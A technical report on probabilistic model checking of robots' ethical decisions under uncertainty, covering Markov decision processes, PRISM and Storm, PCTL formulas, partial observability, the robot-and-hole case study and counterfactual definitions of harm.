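# Probabilistic Model Checking of Ethical Choices Made Under Uncertainty

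## What is checked, and with what tools

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely an event is in a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random. An engineer specifies the system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, then adds a requirement such as "the chance of a collision is at most 1 in 100". A program calculates the chance and compares it with the limit. Researchers first applied the method mainly to randomised algorithms and network protocols. They now also apply it to robots and other autonomous agents, and a small part of that work concerns moral choices, such as whether to squeeze past a person, where to land a failing aircraft, or when to break a rule to save someone.

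Agents that face such choices rarely know what their actions will lead to. A robot that edges past a person in a corridor, for example, will occasionally touch them. Judging the robot means comparing how often this happens, which probabilistic model checking computes within a model, with a limit that people have to set.

### Checking every run

Ordinary model checking, without probabilities, came first. A model checker takes a model of a system and a property written as a formula in a formal logic, then examines every run the model allows. A run is one sequence of states from the start onwards, and testing samples only some of them. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes three possible results: the property holds, the property fails, or the checker runs out of computing resources. If the checker has no bugs, the first two results are certain,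 but only for the model, which may represent the system poorly.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this technique to ethics. One of their cases was an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The aircraft's software holds four principles (do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property) and ranks harm to people as the worst violation. Each possible landing site is tagged with the principle, if any, that landing there would violate. Landing in a field with people in it violates the principle about people, landing on an empty public road violates the one about property, and landing in an empty field violates none. The model checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only when no empty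 field is available. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states the general result that if the agent picks a plan that violates a principle, all its other options were worse.

That is a real guarantee, but the tags don't include likelihoods. A landing on the road is tagged as risking damage to infrastructure whether the chance of damage is one in three or one in a million.

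If the formula forbids any run that contains a collision, the corridor robot fails whatever it does, because even the careful route leaves a small chance of contact. If the formula requires only that some run avoids a collision, every robot passes, including a reckless one. Neither formula distinguishes a 2% chance of hitting someone from a 0.1% chance, although that difference matters to a person standing in the corridor.

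### Markov chains, decision processes and policies

Assigning probabilities to the runs requires a different kind of model. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A board game in which dice determine every move is a Markov chain, because the players make no choices. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action in each state, and the chosen action fixes the probabilities of the next state.

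*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, Act, P, AP, L). S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the starting state, and Act is a finite set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. AP is a list of basic facts, such as "collision", and L labels each state with the facts that hold there. A harm state is one labelled with the fact that a person has come to harm.

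In the corridor example, a small invented MDP, a robot carrying urgent medicine meets a person blocking the corridor. The robot can try to pass, or wait and see whether the person moves.

| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked (start) | Pass | Collision 0.02; delivered 0.98 |
| Blocked (start) | Wait | Clear 0.5; still blocked 0.4; too late 0.1 |
| Clear | Go | Collision 0.001; delivered 0.999 |

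"Collision", "delivered" and "too late" are end states, which the model never leaves. "Collision" is a harm state. "Too late" may also be one, depending on who is waiting for the medicine and how ill they are. The person who builds the model has to decide, because the mathematics does not determine the answer.

The table gives no probability for choosing "pass" over "wait". This kind of choice is called nondeterminism. A policy (also called a "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary") resolves it by picking the action in each state. Fixing a policy leaves no choices open and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. For instance, under "always wait", the robot moves from "blocked" to "clear" with probability 0.5, stays in "blocked" with probability 0.4, and runs out of time with probability 0.1.

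Policies can also use chance or memory. If a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between "pass" and "wait", the probability of an immediate collision at each toss is 0.01, half the 0.02 probability for passing. A robot that waits twice and then passes has to remember how many times it has waited, so its Markov chain needs three copies of the "blocked" state, one for each count.

Nondeterminism can represent more than the agent's own decisions. Kwiatkowska and Parker also use it for other unknown aspects of a system's behaviour, such as the order in which parallel components run. In the corridor example, the person steps aside with probability 0.5 at each wait. If nobody has observed people in that corridor, the 0.5 is a guess, and a cautious modeller could make the person's move nondeterministic instead. The model checker would then have to allow for whichever behaviour by the person leads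 to the worst outcome.

*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines two uses of an MDP: verification, which checks whether a requirement holds under every policy, and synthesis, which looks for one policy under which it holds. If the robot's program is already written, the model should fix the robot's choices and leave open only those of people and surroundings. If the engineer leaves the robot's choices open too, verification also covers policies that nobody would build into a robot, and a failure may be irrelevant to the actual robot.

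### PRISM and Storm

A probabilistic model checker is a program that does this computation. The two mentioned most in the rest of this report are PRISM and Storm. According to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*, work on the tool began in Birmingham in 1998, its first public release came in 2001, and more than 850 papers relate to it. The current version, 4.11, dates from 9 October 2026. Storm's developers released it as open-source software in 2017, after five years of work. Both programs are free.

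PRISM and Storm both take a model and a formula. The model is usually written in the PRISM language, as a short text that declares variables and lists commands, each with a condition and a set of probabilistic outcomes. Storm also reads this language, so an engineer can run the same model file through both programs. Storm accepts models written in Python too. The formula is written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. One example is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic).

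The output depends on the form of the formula. If the formula states a bound, a probability that the system must not exceed or must at least reach, the output is true or false. In a small example from the PRISM manual, the formula requires a random walk over 11 states to reach the far end with probability 1, and the program prints "Result: true". If the formula leaves the bound blank, the output is the probability itself. In an MDP this probability depends on the policy, so one can ask for the highest and lowest values over all policies. When the event is reaching a harm state, these are the maximum and minimum harm probability, Pmax and Pmin. The program can also produce a policy that attains the requested value.

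Volk and colleagues demonstrate all this on a children's board game called Orchard, in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A die shows one of four fruits, a basket or the raven. Only the basket lets the player choose which fruit to pick. The full model has about 22,500 states, and Storm computes that the best possible play wins with probability 0.6314. Storm also returns the policy that achieves this probability, and another tool reduces a winning policy to the simple rule of picking whichever fruit has the most left.

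Volk and colleagues then calculate how likely the winning policy is to collect all the cherries before the raven comes. The probability is 0.773, compared with 0.912 for a policy aimed at the cherries alone. For a robot, the equivalent would be to compute the policy that best delivers the medicine, hold it fixed, and then calculate how often it hurts someone. A policy that is optimal for one requirement can do noticeably worse on another, so the second requirement has to be checked separately.

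### Where the method came from

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the field to algorithms from the 1980s for computing the probability that a randomised program meets its specification. Randomised algorithms were hard to prove correct by hand, especially when several processes ran at once. PCTL followed, for Markov chains in 1994 and for MDPs in 1995, and by then the field's stated aims included the performance and reliability of computer networks. Safety work came later, and one early study compared two designs for an airbag system against the relevant safety standards and traced the causes of the violations.

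For most of this history, engineers used model checkers to test whether a finished design met its requirements. Kwiatkowska and colleagues observe that the emphasis has moved in recent years towards synthesis, where the engineer states the desired behaviour and the program computes a policy that achieves it. They find the change especially clear in robotics. In one long-running project, mobile robots in offices and care homes use their own control software to recompute their policies as the map of their surroundings changes. In another, computed policies outperformed hand-designed ones in a sea trial of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors.

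The accuracy of every input to the model matters more in synthesis than in verification. A wrong probability in verification gives the engineer a wrong report about a robot, while in synthesis the robot acts on that probability.

### Three questions about an ethical agent

A claim to have verified a robot's ethics could be an answer to any of these questions:

- Does the agent follow its ethical rule?
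- How likely is it that someone comes to harm if the agent does follow the rule?
- Is the rule a good one?

Probabilistic model checking calculates the likelihood of harm. Ordinary model checking can check whether the agent follows its rule, provided someone can write the rule as a formula. PRISM can do some of this checking too, since it also accepts models without probabilities. No program determines whether the rule is good, although a startling probability of harm is a reason to reconsider it.

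*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a case in which the answers differ. A robot crosses a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two simulated humans share the grid, and at each time step each has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot can prevent a fall by blocking a human's way. Its ethical component, the "consequence engine", simulates every available move and scores the outcomes. It keeps only the moves that are least bad for the humans and, among those, the ones least bad for the robot. The robot then takes the remaining move that brings it closest to its goal.

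The model checker proved that the engine applies its rule: whenever the engine selects a move that it predicts will end with a human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other move. The proof covered all combinations of four possible outcomes across four abstract actions, so it does not depend on the grid's layout.

The team then exported the grid model to PRISM. Human 1 never falls in. Human 2 falls in with probability 0.71875.

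The cause is the robot's opening move. Until the humans have moved, the robot cannot detect that they are in danger, so the engine removes only the moves whose path would run into the hole or a human. The robot cannot reach its goal in one move, so it heads for the far corner, the閉closest square to the goal that it can safely reach. By the time human 2 approaches the edge, the hole lies between them and the robot cannot get across. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that a harmless move leads to a position where every option is bad. The robot followed its rule throughout, but a human still fell nearly three times in four, which a yes-or-no check of the rule could not have shown.

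The figure of 0.71875 is also correct only for the grid model, and it is a poor forecast for experiments with physical robots. In the earlier experiments on which the model is based, which used small robots, the rescuer saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the crudeness of their grid, where the robot can reach any square in a single step, and also note that the humans move differently. The 2015 work treats the question of whether humans should always rank above the robot as decided elsewhere.

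The smart home that would not evacuate people failed because of the rule it was given. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, gave a house-control agent the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. The agent's task was to get people out of a burning house at night. Having the lights on scored −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe scored +10, so the overall balance was clearly positive. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, which made a bad consequence the means to the rescue, so the agent ruled out the evacuation.

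The software had applied the principle correctly, but the developers had not foreseen how the principle would apply to a −1 for electricity. The team behind the original system could not agree on how to repair the example. Dennis and Fisher think that people asked to approve the model could easily have missed the problem too. They lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer part of the chain of means.

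They compare the question of whether the agent follows its rule to verification in software engineering (was the system built correctly?), and the question of whether the rule is right to validation (was it the correct system to build?). The likelihood of harm fits neither category, which may be one reason people so often confuse it with the other two questions. For validation they propose checks on specific scenarios, for example that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. The formula for such a check has to state the right action, which is possible for a fire because everyone agrees on what the house should do, but not for a dilemma with no agreed answer.

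## Building a model of the choice and its consequences

Before running a model checker, the modeller has to decide what a state contains, how far ahead the model runs, whether to fix the agent's policy, and how to treat other people's moves. These decisions can matter more than the individual probabilities. In the corridor example, a robot that always waits delivers the medicine too late with probability 0.17. Storing more about the person in the state raises that probability to 0.30, and assuming the worst case for the person's moves raises it to 1.

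### What counts as a state

In a Markov model, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action, so each state has to include everything about the past that affects the future.

The corridor model has a single "blocked" state, which is wrong if people differ. Suppose that half the people who block the corridor are attentive and half wear headphones:

| Person | Result of one "wait" | Collision if the robot passes |
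|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Clear 0.9; too late 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Wearing headphones | Clear 0.1; still blocked 0.8; too late 0.1 | 0.039 |
| Average of the two | Clear 0.5; still blocked 0.4; too late 0.1 | 0.02 |

The averages equal the numbers in the original model, so an engineer who recorded only the first action of each encounter could not tell the two models apart. The models differ at the second wait, because anyone still in the way by then is wearing headphones. The chance of a clear corridor then drops to 0.1, while the original model keeps it at 0.5. If the robot always waits, the medicine arrives too late with probability 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, in the original model. In the model with two kinds of people, the probability is 0.1 for attentive people and 0.5 for those with headphones, which averages 0.30.

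Storing more information in each state fixes this kind of error, but the number of states grows quickly. In the Orchard board game, a cut-down version with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each has 90 states, while the full game has about 22,500. Volk and colleagues kept the model small by leaving out the number of players and the contents of the basket, since neither affects who wins. A counter with no upper limit, such as the number of times a robot has waited, makes the model infinite. Some very large finite models can still be analysed. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an analysis of Bluetooth on models with more than 10 billion states, which was feasible because the protocol is so regular.

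Leaving too much out of a model is harder to notice than putting too much in, because the software runs out of memory when a model is too large but still runs when a variable is missing. Without that variable, the software treats two different situations as the same state and cannot detect that they differ.

The order of chance and choice in a model also matters, because a policy can use anything that has already happened. In Orchard, the player rolls the die before choosing, so Volk and colleagues split each round into two steps. If a corridor model lets the person move before the robot chooses, the robot can react to a movement that a real robot might detect too late.

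### How far ahead to look

An agent may predict the results of its actions up to some horizon, which is part of its policy. The analysis has a separate horizon, the period over which the model checker adds up the probability of harm. The analysis horizon should normally be longer than the agent's, or the analysis will also miss harm that occurs after the agent's prediction ends.

An agent needs computing time to simulate the consequences of its actions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the physical robot on which the grid model with the hole was later based. Every half second, the robot's software simulated each possible action 10 seconds into the future. It could simulate about 300 seconds of activity in that half second, enough for 30 actions. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have reduced this to 15.

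A short horizon leaves out harm that takes time to develop. The robot that always waits is too late with probability 0.1 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.17 in the long run. With an unlimited horizon, a robot that meets a blocked corridor every day will eventually hit somebody with probability 1, whether it waits or pushes past, so the check can't distinguish a careful robot from a reckless one. The corridor example avoids this by ending at delivery, but a model of a robot's working life must cover a stated period.

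### Fixing the policy or leaving it open

If the modeller fixes the policy, the model is a Markov chain with a single probability of harm. A corridor robot that always waits has a collision probability of about 0.0008, and one that passes at once has a collision probability of 0.02. If the modeller leaves the choice open, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP), and these two numbers are the minimum and maximum probabilities of harm.

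A fixed policy suits a finished robot, but the policy in the model may differ from the code, perhaps in a seemingly minor detail such as which of two equally good moves the program takes. An open policy covers controllers that have not been written yet and ones that change after deployment. With an open policy, a maximum harm probability within the bound means that every policy in the model is acceptable, including the real one, while a minimum within the bound shows only that an acceptable policy exists.

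An engineer who knows most of the program can combine the two, specifying what it certainly does and leaving open the ties and the parts that are still undecided.

### Other people's moves

Assigning probabilities to a person's moves produces a forecast for the average encounter. It also assumes that people will keep behaving as they did when they were observed, but people who learn that a robot always gives way may stop stepping aside for it. Such models can be detailed where records of behaviour exist. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a model of patients with insulin pumps that uses patterns of behaviour researchers extracted from clinical data.

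Leaving the person's moves nondeterministic requires no data and covers every way the person might behave. Suppose that each wait still carries a 0.1 chance of being too late, but the person decides freely whether to move. In the worst case, the person never moves, so a robot that always waits is too late with probability 1. Passing at once still has a collision probability of only 0.02, so this cautious assumption about the person makes squeezing past them look safer than waiting.

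That comparison is lopsided because the 0.02 also depends on what the person does. If the person may step into the robot's path at any moment, passing is certain to cause a collision in the worst case, and the check cannot distinguish between the two actions. Worst-case models of people are useful only if they limit what a person can do. For example, if the person always moves by the third wait, the probability of being too late is at most 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

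A subtler error is to leave both the robot's and the person's choices open in the same MDP. The model checker then resolves both in the same direction. To compute the minimum probability of harm, it selects the best robot policy together with the most helpful person, one who steps aside the first time the robot waits. The resulting guarantee therefore depends on the person's cooperation.

The remedy is a stochastic game, a model in which each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the value of such a game as what one side can ensure whatever the other side does. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, computes this value. In one of their examples, a human operator partly controls a drone, and the analysis shows how the operator's accuracy affects the mission time and the risk of straying into restricted airspace. Assuming that the person tries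 to cause harm is pessimistic for most people, but the robot no longer gets credit for their cooperation.

Robots often use a cruder method than any of these and predict a single course for each person. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, the robot's simulation assumes that a human walks straight towards an object, does not know which objects are dangerous, and stops within half a metre of the robot. The team verified the robot's decision module with every combination of inputs it might receive, so the proof holds even when people's behaviour differs from these assumptions. But it shows only that the module picks the best option according to the information it has, which may be wrong.

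### When the agent cannot see the true state

An MDP policy can use the whole state, but real agents have sensors with limited range and accuracy. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) calls the assumption of complete information "a major shortcoming" of MDPs. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations and links each state to the observation the agent receives there. A POMDP policy must make the same choice after any two histories with the same observations and actions.

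What the agent can do is keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state q is

b′(q) = Σ b(q′) · T(o, q | q′, a) / P(o | b, a)

where the sum runs over the possible previous states q′, T is the probability of observing o and moving to q, and the denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1. Suppose the corridor robot cannot detect headphones. It starts with a belief of 0.5 for each kind of person. If one wait leaves the corridor blocked, the belief in headphones becomes (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0), which is 1.

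A robot that waits once and then squeezes past only squeezes past people wearing headphones, so the collision probability at that moment is 0.039, nearly double the average. Over the whole encounter, its collision probability is 0.0161 in the more detailed model, compared with 0.0085 in the original corridor model. The robot therefore meets a bound of 0.01 only in the original model.

If the robot's choices were left open, including the headphones in an ordinary MDP would not be enough. The model checker would then consider the policy of passing only attentive people, at a risk of 0.001 each time, which the real robot cannot follow because it cannot tell who is attentive. Every policy available under partial observation is also available under full observation, so assuming full observation can make the minimum harm probability too low and the maximum too high, but never the reverse. If every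 policy is safe under full observation, every policy is therefore also safe under partial observation, but a policy computed under full observation may be useless to the real robot.

Memory also becomes more important. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a six-square grid in which a robot cannot tell two of the squares apart. If the robot chooses each move using only its current observation, it has no chance of reaching its goal while avoiding a hazard. With memory, it can succeed by going east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the right square, and then south.

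POMDPs are harder to analyze than MDPs. For an MDP, a computer can find the maximum probability of reaching a state in polynomial time. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can compute this maximum or even approximate it to within one third. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this result to Madani, Hanks and Condon.

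Fijalkow and colleagues point out that the maximum probability of staying safe can be approximated in every POMDP. The minimum probability of harm is 1 minus that value, so it can be approximated too. No such general method exists for the maximum probability of harm or the maximum probability of delivering the medicine.

Fijalkow and colleagues prove that approximation is still possible whenever the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The corridor example with headphones meets this condition as long as nobody puts them on or takes them off during the encounter, because the hidden fact never changes and the robot observes everything else. Limiting the number of steps also helps, and *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) does this for agent programs that reason with probabilistic beliefs.

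For other cases, PRISM and Storm compute lower and upper bounds on the probability. One method, from *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020), selects a finite set of beliefs and solves an ordinary MDP over them, which gives an upper bound on the maximum probability. If the permitted probability of harm falls between the two bounds, the check is inconclusive. The engineer can use more beliefs, but in general nothing guarantees that the gap will close.

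### The robot and the hole

The 2015 study of the robot and the hole involved nearly all of these decisions, and it can be compared with an experiment that used physical robots.

In the consequence engine that Winfield and colleagues built, being safe scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and falling into the hole 10. The reasons for choosing these numbers are a separate matter, but their order determines what the robot does. In an example with a human walking towards the hole, the robot has four options:

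| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The human's score comes first and a collision is better than a fall, so the robot moves ahead and to the right and deliberately bumps into the human.

Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine in Java, the language their model checker could examine. They also replaced the arena with the five-by-five grid, where the robot and both humans start in a column along one side. For each possible move, the software works out which squares the robot would cross and records any collision or fall. It also records a human standing next to the hole as falling. The engine adds the two humans' scores together before comparing the moves.

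The model checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall, because they sometimes do. The team did prove the weaker statement that if a human is in danger and the robot has a safe path to that human, the human never falls. Surprisingly, this holds for each of the two humans, even though both can be in danger at once and the robot can reach only one of them in time. Whenever both were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and human 2, so the robot had no safe path to human 2. The statement is therefore true of human 2 only because its condition excludes the cases in which human 2 falls.

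The separate proof that the engine applies its rule used four abstract actions instead of the grid. It covered 65,536 cases, one for every combination of the four outcomes (human in hole, robot in hole, human in collision, robot in collision) across those actions.

This proof takes the predicted outcomes as given, and the predictions extend only one action ahead, so it is compatible with the PRISM result that human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. PRISM found a danger that the engine's predictions did not cover because it followed the model through all the later steps.

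The robot's opening move to the far corner, which put the hole between it and human 2, depended on a small programming decision. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among the squares it could safely reach that were equally far from the hole. If they had left that choice open, PRISM could have computed the highest and lowest probability of a fall, and the difference would have shown how much the choice affected that probability.

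In the physical experiment, the two robots that played the humans drove steadily towards a virtual hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), an account by Winfield, gives the results of all 33 runs:

| Outcome | Grid model | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans safe | 28% | 9% (3 runs) |
| One human safe | 72% | 48% (16 runs) |
| Neither safe | 0% | 42% (14 runs) |

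The 0% in the last row is the model's worst error, because it rules out something that happened in 14 of the 33 runs. Winfield found the cause on video, and calls it dithering. The robot would set off towards one human, detect the other, turn round, and lose so much time that it reached neither. The grid model has no state for this, because its robot crosses the whole grid in one step and is never halfway between two people.

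The humans also move differently. In the grid, coin tosses decide when each human moves. In the arena, small variations in starting time and direction decided which human the robot detected first, and Winfield and colleagues attribute the successful rescues to this noise. The decision rules differ too, because the physical robot added up weighted scores for danger and for distance to its goal, while the Java version puts humans strictly first. A model meant to predict the physical runs would need at least a robot that moves one square at a time and a record of which human it is heading for.

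### Translating an agent program into an MDP

Rewriting the engine by hand could introduce further differences between the model and the robot. An alternative is to generate the model from the agent's program. This is easiest when the program already makes its choices explicit, as belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs do. Beliefs are the agent's information about its situation, desires are what it should bring about, and intentions are the plans it is carrying out. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a triggering event and a condition under which it applies.

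*Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) translates programs written in Can, a BDI language, into MDPs. Each MDP state consists of the pending events, the agent's current beliefs and its partly executed plans. A program often leaves open which event to handle, which plan to use or which intention to advance next, and each option becomes an action in the MDP. For each action the agent takes in the world, the programmer lists the possible results, such as a door opening or staying shut, and gives each a probability. Software then builds the full set of states and exports it to PRISM and Storm.

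In earlier work the team had fixed the agent's choices by hand, for instance by having it take tasks in a set order or in turn. Leaving the choices open shows how much the outcome depends on them. For example, a robot must wrap and store two products before they spoil. With cheap wrapping, the wrapping and the move to storage each fail with probability 0.3, and with expensive wrapping each fails with probability 0.1. The maximum probability of storing both products safely is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, because four steps must all succeed. The minimum is 0, because a robot that divides its time badly misses the deadlines.

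The other example is a rover that has to carry out experiments at two sites and return to base. Every movement succeeds, but the minimum probability of completing the mission is again 0, because the rover can drive to one site, switch to the other task before doing the experiment, drive to the other site, and switch back. Can discards failed plans, so eventually the rover has no plan left for moving. The model checker found this fault without anyone needing to watch a video, and it is much the same as the dithering between two humans.

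A real rover might not behave like this, depending on how its software schedules tasks. Archibald and colleagues model the rules of the language, and a particular implementation may resolve the choices those rules leave open in a fixed order that never causes the problem. Their two examples also contain no people. All the tasks are present from the start, and chance affects only the results of the agent's own actions. A modeller who used the translation for a robot in a corridor would still have to add the person and decide whether to assign probabilities to that person's moves.

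## Writing the ethical requirement as a formula

A model checker cannot use "do not endanger people" as it stands, because the requirement doesn't specify which people it covers, what counts as danger, how long the robot has to comply or how much risk is acceptable. In PCTL, the engineer specifies these by choosing a label, a temporal operator, a time limit and a bound. One translation for the corridor robot is `P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]`, which means that the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "collision" is at most 0.01. Another engineer could translate the requirement differently and get the opposite verdict on the same robot.

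### The probability operator

PCTL has state formulas (φ), which are true or false in a single state, and path formulas (ψ), which are true or false of a whole run:

```
φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | P~p [ ψ ]
ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤k φ
```

Here a is a label, ~ stands for <, ≤, ≥ or >, p is a probability and k is a number of steps. X means "in the next state" and U means "until". The formula P~p [ ψ ] is true in a state if the total probability of the runs from that state that satisfy ψ meets the bound ~p. F means "eventually", and F φ is short for true U φ.

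| Operator | True of a run if | Ethical requirement | PRISM notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (eventually) | The state occurs at some point | Do not hit anyone | `P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]` |
| U (until) | The second state occurs, and the first condition holds at every step before it | Deliver the medicine without hitting anyone first | `P>=0.8 [ !"collision" U "delivered" ]` |
| F<=k (within k steps) | The state occurs within k steps | Do not be too late within the first two steps | `P<=0.15 [ F<=2 "too_late" ]` |

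The delivery requirement holds in the corridor model, because even the robot that always waits delivers without a collision with probability 0.8325. The lateness requirement also holds, because the highest probability of being too late within the time limit is 0.14. Without the limit it would fail, because that probability rises to 0.17 in the long run. The time limit in an MDP counts transitions, so the modeller has to decide how long a step lasts before checking a requirement given in minutes.

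The consent rule "do not enter the room until the occupant agrees" can be written as `P>=1 [ !"inside" W "agreed" ]`, where W is the "weak until" operator listed in PRISM's *The P operator*. With the ordinary until operator, U, the formula would also require the occupant to agree at some point, so a robot that respects a refusal and stays outside for good would violate it.

### Every policy or some policy

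On an MDP, PRISM counts a formula with a probability bound as true only if every policy meets the bound. It therefore compares an upper bound with the maximum probability and a lower bound with the minimum, as PRISM's tutorial slides set out.

In the corridor example, the collision probability is highest when the robot passes at once (Pmax = 0.02), so `P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]`, which requires every policy to meet the bound, is false. The probability is lowest when the robot always waits (Pmin = 0.0005/0.6, or about 0.00083), so some policy easily meets the bound. An engineer who confuses "every policy" with "some policy" might reject a robot that only needs a better policy, or approve a robot that pushes past people on the grounds that a more patient one would have been safe.

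The formula `P>0.01 [ F "collision" ]` is also false, even though it looks like the opposite of the original, because it requires every policy to exceed 0.01 and the patient policy does not. To ask whether some policy meets the bound, the engineer can write `!(P>0.01 [ F "collision" ])`, which means that not every policy exceeds it and is true in the corridor. A `Pmin=?` query is easier to read, though the engineer must compare the result with the bound by hand. In PRISM-games, the engineer can instead write `<<robot>> P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]`, which is true if the robot can keep within the bound "no matter the behaviour of the other players", so the result does not depend on the person being helpful.

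An engineer who asks whether some policy meets two requirements also has to check both together, because the policy that meets one may not meet the other. In the corridor, some policy has a collision probability of at most 0.01, and some policy delivers the medicine with probability at least 0.95, but no policy does both. Even if the robot chooses at random between passing and waiting, its delivery probability is at most 0.903 when its collision probability is kept to 0.01. Requirements on every policy can be checked separately, because if all policies meet each requirement, all policies meet both.

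Since P produces a state formula, one P can go inside another. `P>0.5 [ F "harm" ]` is true in exactly the states where even the best policy will probably end in harm. The robot that put the hole between itself and a human had moved into such a trap state. To test whether a finished robot does this, the engineer can find the trap states in a model that leaves the choices open, label them, and then compute how often the robot's fixed policy reaches one. A single nested formula about the fixed policy would not work, because the inner P would describe what this robot goes on to do rather than what the best policy could still do.

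### Choosing the harm state

The label in the formula decides what the number counts, and the checker accepts any label.

The model's initial states determine whether a bound limits the average risk across people or the risk to each kind of person, because PRISM checks a formula from every initial state. Suppose again that half the people in the corridor wear headphones, and that the robot hits them with probability 0.039 when it passes, compared with 0.001 for attentive people. If the model has a single initial state and draws the person at random, Pmax is 0.02 and a bound of 0.025 holds. If the model has one initial state for each kind of person, the same bound fails because the risk to people with headphones is 0.039.

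With two people in the corridor at once, the engineer also has to choose whether to bound the probability of hitting each person or the probability of hitting at least one. If the robot hits each with probability 0.008, independently, each probability meets a bound of 0.01, but the probability that it hits at least one is about 0.016. F also counts a run only once, even if two people are injured in it, so adding up harm across people requires utilities.

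**Injury or exposure.** "Endanger" literally means exposing someone to danger, whether or not they are hurt. If squeezing past a person counts as endangering them, a robot that passes immediately reaches the harm state with probability 1, and a bound of 0.01 practically bans passing. If only contact counts, the probability is 0.02. Counting exposure is stricter, and near misses are easier to observe than injuries, but a bound that suits one label makes little sense for the other.

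**Harm done or harm allowed.** Leaving "too late" out of the harm states treats the patient who needs the medicine as none of the robot's business. Including it reverses the ranking of the two simplest policies:

| Harm states | Pass at once | Always wait |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Collision or too late | 0.02 | 0.1675 |

### Bad outcomes and harm the agent caused

Even with a well-chosen label, a formula of the form `P=? [ F "harm" ]` gives only the probability that someone is harmed, which includes cases where that person would have been harmed whatever the agent did.

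Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a death rate of 0.2, so the formula gives the same result for both. Doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have survived without it.

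Their definition compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action ā. The harm of action a with outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default could have produced, and U is the person's utility. The maximum with 0 keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better. If the default is no treatment, survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the probability that the patient dies after the treatment and would have lived without it. This is 0 for treatment 1. For treatment 2 it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, on the assumption that the allergy that makes the treatment fatal is independent of the robustness that lets half the patients survive untreated.

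Richens and colleagues also prove that scoring outcomes differently doesn't solve the problem. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, which includes the probability of reaching a harm state. Under mild conditions, for each such objective there is some change in the environment after which an agent optimising that objective may choose needlessly harmful actions, meaning that another action would have been less harmful with at least as much expected utility.

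Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from causation. In their definition an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse for the person than a default utility, roughly what the person could reasonably expect.
- The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome as opposed to a better one.

The default utility distinguishes harming someone from merely failing to benefit them. For example, not tipping harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects them.

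"Caused" has a technical meaning here. Under the simplest test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues allow some other facts to be held at their actual values during this test. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so under the simple test the heart attack did not harm him. But if one holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

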